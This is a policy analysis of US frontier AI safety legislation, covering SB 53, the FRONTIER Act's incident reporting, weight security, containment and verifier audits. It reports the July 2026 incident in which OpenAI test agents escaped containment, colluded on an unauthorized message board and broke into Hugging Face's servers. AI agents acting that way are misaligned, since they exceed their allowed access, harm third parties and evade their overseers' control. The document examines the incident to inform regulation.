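Most of section 4 has a precedent in California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a means of shutting models down. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a compromise that required transparency without regulatory control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 requires safety plans from large developers, and transparency reports and incident reports from every frontier developer.

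The federal bill is stricter in several places. The California provisions in this table come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4 (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
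| When loss of control counts as an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the Under Secretary accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

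The reporting periods also start differently. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers that SB 53 does not define "discover", the term that determines when its deadlines start. The federal test of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief is clearer, though a company could still dispute when its staff knew enough.

New York came closer to controlling releases. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would not have needed a licence, but honestly reporting a model's dangers would not have been enough to comply. The state could have sued over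 the release itself, and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after New York legislators agreed to amend it. They had been willing to pass a ban but gave it up in negotiations with her, so it never took effect. The amended law follows California's approach by requiring published frameworks and incident reports, although it keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. It lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the measures from California, New York and Illinois, which are now law.

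### The first year of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that risk level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

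The dispute shows how difficult it is to enforce promises that a company wrote itself. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a minimal standard, under which companies must adopt a safety plan of their choice and not violate it or lie about it. If OpenAI's reading of its own plan is correct, it met that standard. An outside group could at least compare the plan with OpenAI's safety report, because both were public.

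The advocacy group ARI had predicted this sort of enforcement. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to verify compliance, so it relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with a yearly compliance audit.

A more serious case, the Hugging Face breach in July, fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. The agent had escaped and broken into another company's servers, but the breach did not meet the law's definition of an incident because the agent had not physically injured anyone. This is strong evidence against California's definition but weaker evidence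 against incident reporting in general, since the broader federal definition would probably have covered the breach.

Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. He alleges that the company's practices are a public nuisance and violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta also complains that a lack of transparency hides the full extent of the company's violations, even though California's transparency law covers OpenAI.

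There is little evidence about routine compliance. According to ZwillGen, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must begin publishing anonymized annual figures on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed, if any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law has been slow to generate such evidence, though a year is a short time in which to judge it.

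Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation because it requires disclosure rather than pre-deployment approval, and that rules should respond to demonstrated risks. But in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose stronger rules, and on 18 November he released recommendations from a panel of experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that these would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Demonstrated risks have already pushed the state towards the controls that Newsom vetoed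 in 2024.

### The First Amendment objection

Disclosure is the mildest form of regulation, but it has its own constitutional problem. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that dictate what someone must say. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity, even though that information was factual.

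Courts often review commercial disclosure requirements more leniently. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) upheld an Ohio rule that lawyers advertising "no fee unless you win" must mention that clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend this test and sided with pregnancy clinics that California had ordered to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

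A developer's best precedents against disclosure duties are two 2024 decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, because this would force them to state opinions on contentious subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against requiring online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. A safety framework similarly requires a company to say which risks it considers catastrophic and whether its own product creates them, and AI researchers disagree sharply about such questions.

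The government can reasonably reply that the Ninth Circuit was worried about California using reports to influence which lawful speech people could see online, whereas a framework deals with weapons, stolen software and loss of control. Companies already have to report drug side effects, workplace injuries and financial risks, and the majority in *NIFLA* said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. Precedents from the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, are mixed. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), it applied *Zauderer* beyond the prevention of deception and upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, it rejected a rule that would have made companies describe products as not found to be "conflict free".

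The free-speech objection is strongest against section 4's published framework, in which a company has to explain publicly its judgements about future risk. Incident reports should be fairly safe, because they state that an event happened and go confidentially to a regulator. Registration is safer still. If a court struck down the framework requirement, Congress could respond by requiring the assessment and keeping the results confidential. It could also require developers to run specified tests, which regulates conduct more than speech. A successful challenge to disclosure might therefore leave legislators with more burdensome options.

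### The hypothetical release under section 4

If the FRONTIER Act had become law in its July form two years ago, the developer with $6 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 x 10^26 operations would now have a disclosure statement on file and a framework on its website. If its engineers had been using the model for four months, the Under Secretary would also have received at least one confidential summary of the risks.

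The company now assesses the model under its framework. If the results stay below its thresholds, it can write the transparency report, redact the details of its safeguards, send the unredacted copy to the Under Secretary and launch the same afternoon without waiting for a reply. If it launched without the report, the penalty could reach $1 million a day, compared with its average revenue of about $5.5 million a day over the past three years.

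Suppose the model exceeds a threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and the framework rules out release without stronger safeguards. The company can add the safeguards, keep the model in-house or change the framework. If it changes the framework, it can still launch the same day and has 30 days to publish its reasons.

Three weeks after the launch, the company's security team finds that an intruder has copied the weights. The company has 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. If the theft also creates an imminent risk to life, it has 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Section 4 doesn't require the company to withdraw the model, and withdrawing it would not affect the stolen copy.

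## What do cybersecurity mandates demand?

An incident report tells the government about a theft that has already happened. A cybersecurity mandate is supposed to prevent it, but "AI cybersecurity" has three meanings in the debate over these bills:

- Weight security means keeping intruders from stealing or altering a model.
- Containment means keeping a model from breaking out of the environment in which its developer tests or uses it.
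- Attack testing means finding out whether a model can break into other people's systems.

Only attack testing evaluates how dangerous the model is. The voluntary reviews in the June executive order and the mandatory review in the American AI Security Act are both attack tests. MeriTalk reports that the mandatory review would also check whether the model can help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Inspections of weight security or containment examine the developer's networks, staff and procedures, and may not show what the model can do for a customer.

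The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop voluntary standards for protecting AI models from foreign exploitation and for using AI to defend critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. AI developers would not be required to follow either set of standards.

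### Protecting the weights

Weights are hard to protect because the developer has to keep using them. A popular model's weights have to be on thousands of chips, often in several data centres, to answer customers' requests. Engineers also need access to the weights to improve the model. Every extra copy and every extra person with access gives a thief another opportunity.

A developer can keep fewer copies of a model's weights, give fewer employees access to them, require two people to approve any transfer, and use chips that decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware. It can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes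 more than 18 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing.

The usual reference scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, published by the research organization RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

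| RAND level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

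RAND suggests measures for each level but defines the level by whether the attack would probably fail. It judged level 5 out of reach in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

Anthropic, one of the leading companies, said in May 2025 that it had adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data, but that the standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers. That roughly matches level 3, except that it leaves out the most capable insiders. Outsiders have few ways to check such a statement. Even the company may not know if its security has failed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

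Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI policy, argued after the November elections that the Chinese government may already be stealing model weights from American companies. He suggested an unusually strong remedy, in which Congress could make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models.

Actual proposals have been more modest. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required the Government Accountability Office to report on whether existing protections for model weights are sufficient, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Houchin's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that the Pentagon build and test prototype data centres able to resist attacks by nation-states. Such a programme could show developers how to reach RAND's top two security levels,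 but it would not require them to do so.

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not prevent distillation attacks, in which an outsider can copy valuable abilities by sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST and industry begin by agreeing on a definition of these attacks, so a binding standard against them is probably some way off.

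### Describing security and meeting a standard

The FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers the security of model weights mainly in section 4(a)(2)(G). That line requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer carries out cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". It doesn't specify a security level, a type of attacker to defend against or a test. A company that described level 2 defences and maintained them would apparently comply, even if its model were an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

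Section 4(a)(2)(G) also doesn't require the framework to explain how the developer prevents an intruder from running the model on the developer's own computers without transferring or changing the weights. The bill would make the developer report that as unauthorized access. The section doesn't cover training methods either, which a rival could steal and use to build its own model.

Developers could face further security demands under other parts of the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from the "storage" of a model, so a private assessor would have grounds to object if one of the biggest developers protected its model weights poorly. If danger were imminent, the Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending work on a model until its developer put specified security measures in place. The Under Secretary might try to set a minimum security level in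 the regulations on frameworks, but this would raise the same legal doubts as a testing requirement.

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which from 1 January 2027 will require large developers to adopt safeguards to protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A developer can't satisfy that duty by honestly describing poor defences, though it could still argue about how strong the safeguards have to be.

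The closest federal equivalent is already law, but it concerns only defence suppliers. Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insider threats, tampering and theft. It also provides for contracting rules that would make suppliers follow the framework, so its practical effect depends on those rules.

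The main 2026 proposal for defence suppliers is weaker but has a stricter timetable. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. It would apply to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report anything that poses an acute national security risk within 72 hours. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) sets out these terms. Both that article and Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) note that the guidance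 on reducing insider risk would be voluntary. A supplier with weak defences could therefore comply by reporting them, though the Pentagon might then choose another supplier.

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is the bill most likely to carry a stricter rule, because Congress passes one nearly every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions by mid-October. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) offered voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI contractors. MeriTalk reported that the House committee's version included a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's own systems. In late November, lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to China, according to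 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of these provisions reached the final bill, none would require a commercial developer to secure its model weights to a stated level.

Congress could reasonably ask companies only to describe their security. Attackers change their methods faster than Congress amends statutes, and a fixed list of controls can encourage staff to satisfy the list without improving security. High security also slows engineers, who must wait for two approvals and work on isolated machines.

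But if a dangerous model is stolen, its developer bears only part of the harm, so it has too little reason to pay for strong protection. A better law would specify the kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop, let an agency update the technical measures, and have independent experts try to break in. RAND's scale suits this approach because it defines each security level by the kind of attacker that level should stop.

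### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 breach, containment failed during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. An agent is a model running with tools and a task, so a developer can run many agents on one model. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) refers to two models that escaped.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

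According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also from August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and announced it the next day.

No federal law on AI required OpenAI to contain the agents or report their escape. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing access, and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended the break-in. A rule requiring developers to secure model weights would not have addressed the problem either, which was what the agents did while they were running.

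The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would probably have made little difference if it had run from 20 July, because OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, interprets the bill as requiring a report whenever a model breaks out of its test environment, because the bill sets no minimum harm for loss of control. This reading is plausible and would cover the near misses that California's law leaves out. It could also overwhelm the Under Secretary with reports of trivial escapes, so the regulations would need to define "loss of control".

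The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Its published draft would require a report within 15 days and make the developer preserve the model's weights and activity records, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. It makes an exception for structured testing, presumably so that companies can test freely, but this could also exempt the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors could still let companies test freely by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

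None of these reporting duties requires containment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said in August that containment was merely "assumed" in the FRONTIER Act and that he wanted to add explicit guidelines, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's later revision expands incident reporting, but the changes Lau and colleagues list, citing a Politico report, do not include a containment standard. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to develop containment protocols as part of a mandatory evaluation programme.

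A useful standard would cover the agents' access to outside networks, how staff monitor them, and how quickly staff can stop them all. It would involve a trade-off, because a hacking test in a completely sealed environment may be too artificial to show what a model can do. Any law that requires more attack testing should also require containment, or it could cause more incidents like this one.

### Cyber rules for ordinary companies

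AI developers are also subject to some general cybersecurity laws, written with ordinary hackers in mind.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours, once the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and then aimed for May 2026. The proposed rule would probably cover the largest AI developers as part of the information technology sector, and the theft of their model weights would probably count as a substantial incident. But the duty to report falls on the victim of an attack, so in a case like the July breach, Hugging Face might have to file a report and OpenAI would not.

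The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it doesn't require them to do anything. Congress let it lapse in October 2025, then revived it with short extensions, first to the end of January 2026 and then to 30 September 2026. The Great American AI Act draft would have renewed the law until 2035.

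Even when it is in force, the 2015 law may not fit AI well. It covers things like malicious code and signs of an intrusion, so it might not protect a developer that warned competitors about how a model behaved in a test. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) proposed a separate antitrust exemption for sharing information about AI security risks. It would also let companies coordinate strategies to reduce those risks, including by delay. Competitors that agree to hold back products normally risk an antitrust case, so the exemption might affect a release more than many of the security duties would.

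The rules for defence contractors come closest to a fixed standard. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must follow 110 NIST security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon is also phasing in a certification programme that requires outside assessments for many contracts. But these rules protect only the government's information, so a developer could keep the Pentagon's documents on a compliant network and its own model weights on another network that need not comply.

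### Secure models can still be dangerous

A developer could satisfy all of these rules and still release a model that helps a customer make a biological weapon. Its weights would be secure, its test environment would be sealed, and the customer would have a valid account. Security rules restrict access to a model and what it can connect to, but they don't limit the help it gives authorized users.

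Section 4(a)(2)(G) protects only "nonpublic" weights against "unauthorized" transfer. The duty ends when a developer publishes an open model's weights, because the developer has authorized the transfer and the weights are no longer nonpublic.

Security still matters to licensing because someone who steals a model can use it without a licence. The weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them, so a licensing law that took effect only at release would leave them exposed during months of testing and internal use. Foreign spies could even learn from a licence refusal which model was worth stealing.

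Government evaluation can add to the security risk. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over weights, code and training data on request. The NSA is probably better at keeping secrets than most companies, but each transfer creates another copy to defend, and RAND recommends keeping fewer copies. Officials could avoid much of this risk by testing the model on the developer's systems, if they had enough access to test it properly.

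### The hypothetical release under security rules

The developer with $6 billion in revenue is now testing its new model's hacking ability. Several agents escape the test network but do no damage. The FRONTIER Act would probably require the company to report the escape, but the company could still launch the model unless its own framework prohibited it.

The company's framework describes weight security at about RAND's level 3, and an audit confirms that the company has kept its promises. Its $12 billion in AI spending is well above the threshold in S. 5601, so the bill would cover it if it also had $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. It would then have to report its defences to the Pentagon and recertify them every 90 days, but it would not have to raise them to level 4.

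Suppose Congress had enacted a licensing law instead, and an official refused the licence because the model gave too much help with pathogens. The company would have to keep the model off the market. But a foreign intelligence service that had copied the weights a month earlier could still remove the safeguards with a little extra training and run the model on its own chips.

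## When does an outside audit become a safety evaluation?

Under section 4(c) of the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer may pass the audit even if that framework is inadequate. Under section 5, a different body, called an independent verification organization (IVO) or verifier, judges whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate.

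Suppose a company's framework requires staff to spend two days before each release trying to get the model to help with a pathogen, and commits the company to releasing the model if fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. The staff spend the two days and record a success rate of 4%, and the company releases the model. A compliance auditor reads the logs, confirms both figures and passes the company.

An adequacy assessor would fail the same company, because its safeguards would barely slow a patient attacker once the public has the model. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 98% chance of getting through at least once.

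The auditor may also have to report a deviation that doesn't trouble the assessor. For example, the framework might promise five days of testing, and the staff might run a much harder test in four.

An adequacy assessment is closer to a safety evaluation, but an assessor might still reach a judgement from documents and interviews without running the model, or might finish months after the model went on sale.

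### The yearly compliance audit

Section 4(c) would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. It does not need a government licence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

The auditor would see unredacted records and could question staff, although the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. The auditor's report would have to state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

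If an auditor documents a breach of the framework, the attorney general could use the report as evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 come from a similar provision in SB 315, a state law. The Illinois legislature acted shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal audit might replace the Illinois one, since Rep. Trahan's office says the July bill's preemption clause targets SB 315.

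### Who may judge adequacy

An organization would apply to become a verifier by submitting a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the organization's tests and metrics, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work.

The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives also requires a finding that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Read literally, this test is very demanding, because no known method can ensure that a frontier model is safe. Depending on how strictly the Under Secretary applied it, the test might exclude every applicant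 or admit almost any competent one.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that:

- the verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the verifier has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its obligations under section 5; or
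- models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation.

The last ground has an exception. A verifier keeps its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make that correction. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, since one that overlooks a serious flaw could lose its whole business. But the July text lets the developer choose which verifier to hire, so a verifier that recommends too many corrections could lose its client.

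Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, also relies on outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes them as registered with the Commerce Department rather than licensed by it. If registration means only filing a form, the government would have less control over who the evaluators are than under the FRONTIER Act.

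### Does anyone have to test the model?

A very large developer must give its verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. "Systems" would normally include the model, so a verifier could ask to run its own tests. The developer may impose reasonable security rules that are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

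Section 5 doesn't explicitly require the verifier to run the model. The verifier must assess four things: the framework, the company's governance, how the company monitors risk, and how it mitigates the risks it has detected. A requirement to test the model would have to come from the verifier's own plan or from the Under Secretary, who must set minimum requirements for assessments.

An Under Secretary who wanted mandatory testing would have stronger legal authority to require it here than in the regulations on safety frameworks, because the bill expressly delegates the content of assessments. Depending on its strictness, the rule could subject the biggest developers' models to regular outside testing or allow reviews that consist mostly of reading documents.

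### The benefit-against-risk standard

A verifier has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the verifier expects $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model contributes to a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities precisely enough to tell which figure is right.

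The bill also does not specify how to weigh deaths against commercial benefits. One verifier could use the dollar values that federal agencies assign to preventing a death, while another could decide that no amount of convenience justifies a risk of mass killing.

A less obvious problem is that the standard compares totals. Suppose an extra $1 million safeguard would halve the $10 billion expected loss. The model passes without it, since $50 billion is still more than $10 billion. Courts in negligence cases often ask instead whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. By that test, the developer clearly should have added the safeguard.

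Section 5 limits the corrections in a verifier's report to those "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, so a model that already passes may need none, even if making it safer would cost little. A more useful model could also carry more risk and still pass. A better standard would keep the comparison of total benefits and risks as a minimum and also require reasonable precautions beyond it.

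### The clock after a report

The verifier decides how often to report, depending on how serious the risks are and how fast they change, but it must report at least once every six months. Suppose it sends a report on 1 March and finds a weakness in the safeguards. These would be the latest dates for the steps that follow:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The Under Secretary and the developer receive the report simultaneously |
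| 15 March (14 days) | The developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction |
| 22 March (7 days later) | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March (30 days after the report) | The developer files a post-assessment report with Commerce, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |
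| 1 September | The verifier's next regular report is due |

Because the report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, the developer can't negotiate a milder version before the government reads it.

The verifier must follow a faster schedule if new information or a change to a model leads it to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. It has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to reply, the verifier has another seven to give its opinion, and everything must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or a substantial modification.

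If the verifier determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

### What happens if the developer refuses?

None of these dates depends on when the developer releases a model. The developer could receive a favourable report on 1 March, finish a much more capable model on 2 March and launch it a week later. The verifier could ask to examine the new model first, but section 5 doesn't require the developer to announce a planned release or wait for the verifier to finish. The next regular report might therefore arrive after the public had used the model for nearly six months.

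An unfavourable report wouldn't prevent a release either. Developers would face penalties for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, missing a filing, or lying in a post-assessment report. The July text contains no penalty merely for declining a recommended correction. The developer would have to tell the verifier what actions it has taken "or intends to take", but a truthful answer of "none" would probably meet that requirement.

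A court would be unlikely to base a penalty of $1 million a day on the bill's references to corrective action, though a prosecutor could cite them. Section 5(b) refers to "corrective action obligations", but the section never creates an obligation for the developer to make a correction. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that clause concerns the licensing and oversight of verifiers, so the corrective action it mentions is most naturally the verifier's own.

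A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, even if its safeguards are excellent, but not for the inadequacy of a framework it follows, even after a government-licensed expert has reported the problem. Checking whether a developer follows its framework therefore has stronger legal consequences than checking whether the framework is adequate, even though the public learns less about safety from the first check.

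Refusal would still have consequences. The original finding would appear, with redactions, on the developer's website. State attorneys general who had opted in would receive it, and someone injured by the model could use it as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. However, the verifier's later opinion on the developer's response goes only to the developer and then to Commerce, and section 5 doesn't require either to publish it. Customers might therefore read about a weakness without learning that the verifier thought the developer's plan to fix it was useless.

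Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raises a similar concern, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

The licence in Section 5 is for verifiers. The Under Secretary can stop a careless verifier from operating, but has no power under that section to block the release of a dangerous model.

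### The revisions of 19 November

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The text had still not appeared a week later, when Broadband Breakfast described the new version as a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that developers would also have to disclose their use of AI to build new models largely without human help (known as recursive self-improvement) and submit to audits of it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

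Four other changes attributed to the revision would matter more for evaluation: guaranteed access for evaluators, government assignment of evaluators to companies, binding corrective orders and a new Office of AI Security. Lau and colleagues don't mention them in their account, and the terms of these changes are uncertain without a bill text.

Guaranteed access would help most if it covered models before release, including versions without their usual safeguards. A verifier that sees only the finished product can test whether the safeguards work, but may not learn how dangerous the model would be if someone removed them. The July text already grants access on request, so the improvement would depend on what the new wording adds. Guaranteed access would still give verifiers only a right to test, which is weaker than a duty to test.

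If the government assigned verifiers to developers, developers could no longer choose a lenient one, and verifiers would no longer risk losing a client by displeasing it. The standard that verifiers apply could stay the same.

**Binding corrective orders** would be the largest change. A developer that left a serious flaw unrepaired after an order would be breaking the law, and could no longer satisfy its duties by writing "none". An order signed by a government official on a verifier's advice would be legally safer than one issued by the verifier alone. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some private coal producers set binding terms for others, though courts have since accepted private bodies that work under a government agency's control.

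**The Office of AI Security** would fill a gap in the July text. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary's office. That line has the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and would then have to license verifiers and review a steady flow of reports. A properly established office could do this work much better, but it would also need money and staff.

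If the final text contains all four and the rules require testing, outside assessment would become, in most respects, a mandatory safety evaluation for the biggest developers. The evaluator would be independent and able to test the model, and a bad result could have legal consequences. But a developer could still release a model without passing the evaluation or getting approval, and the government would have to find a problem and act on it. An order that kept an unreleased model off the market until its developer fixed a fault would come very close to a pre-release requirement. Only the bill text can show whether corrective orders could go that far.

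### The case for private verifiers

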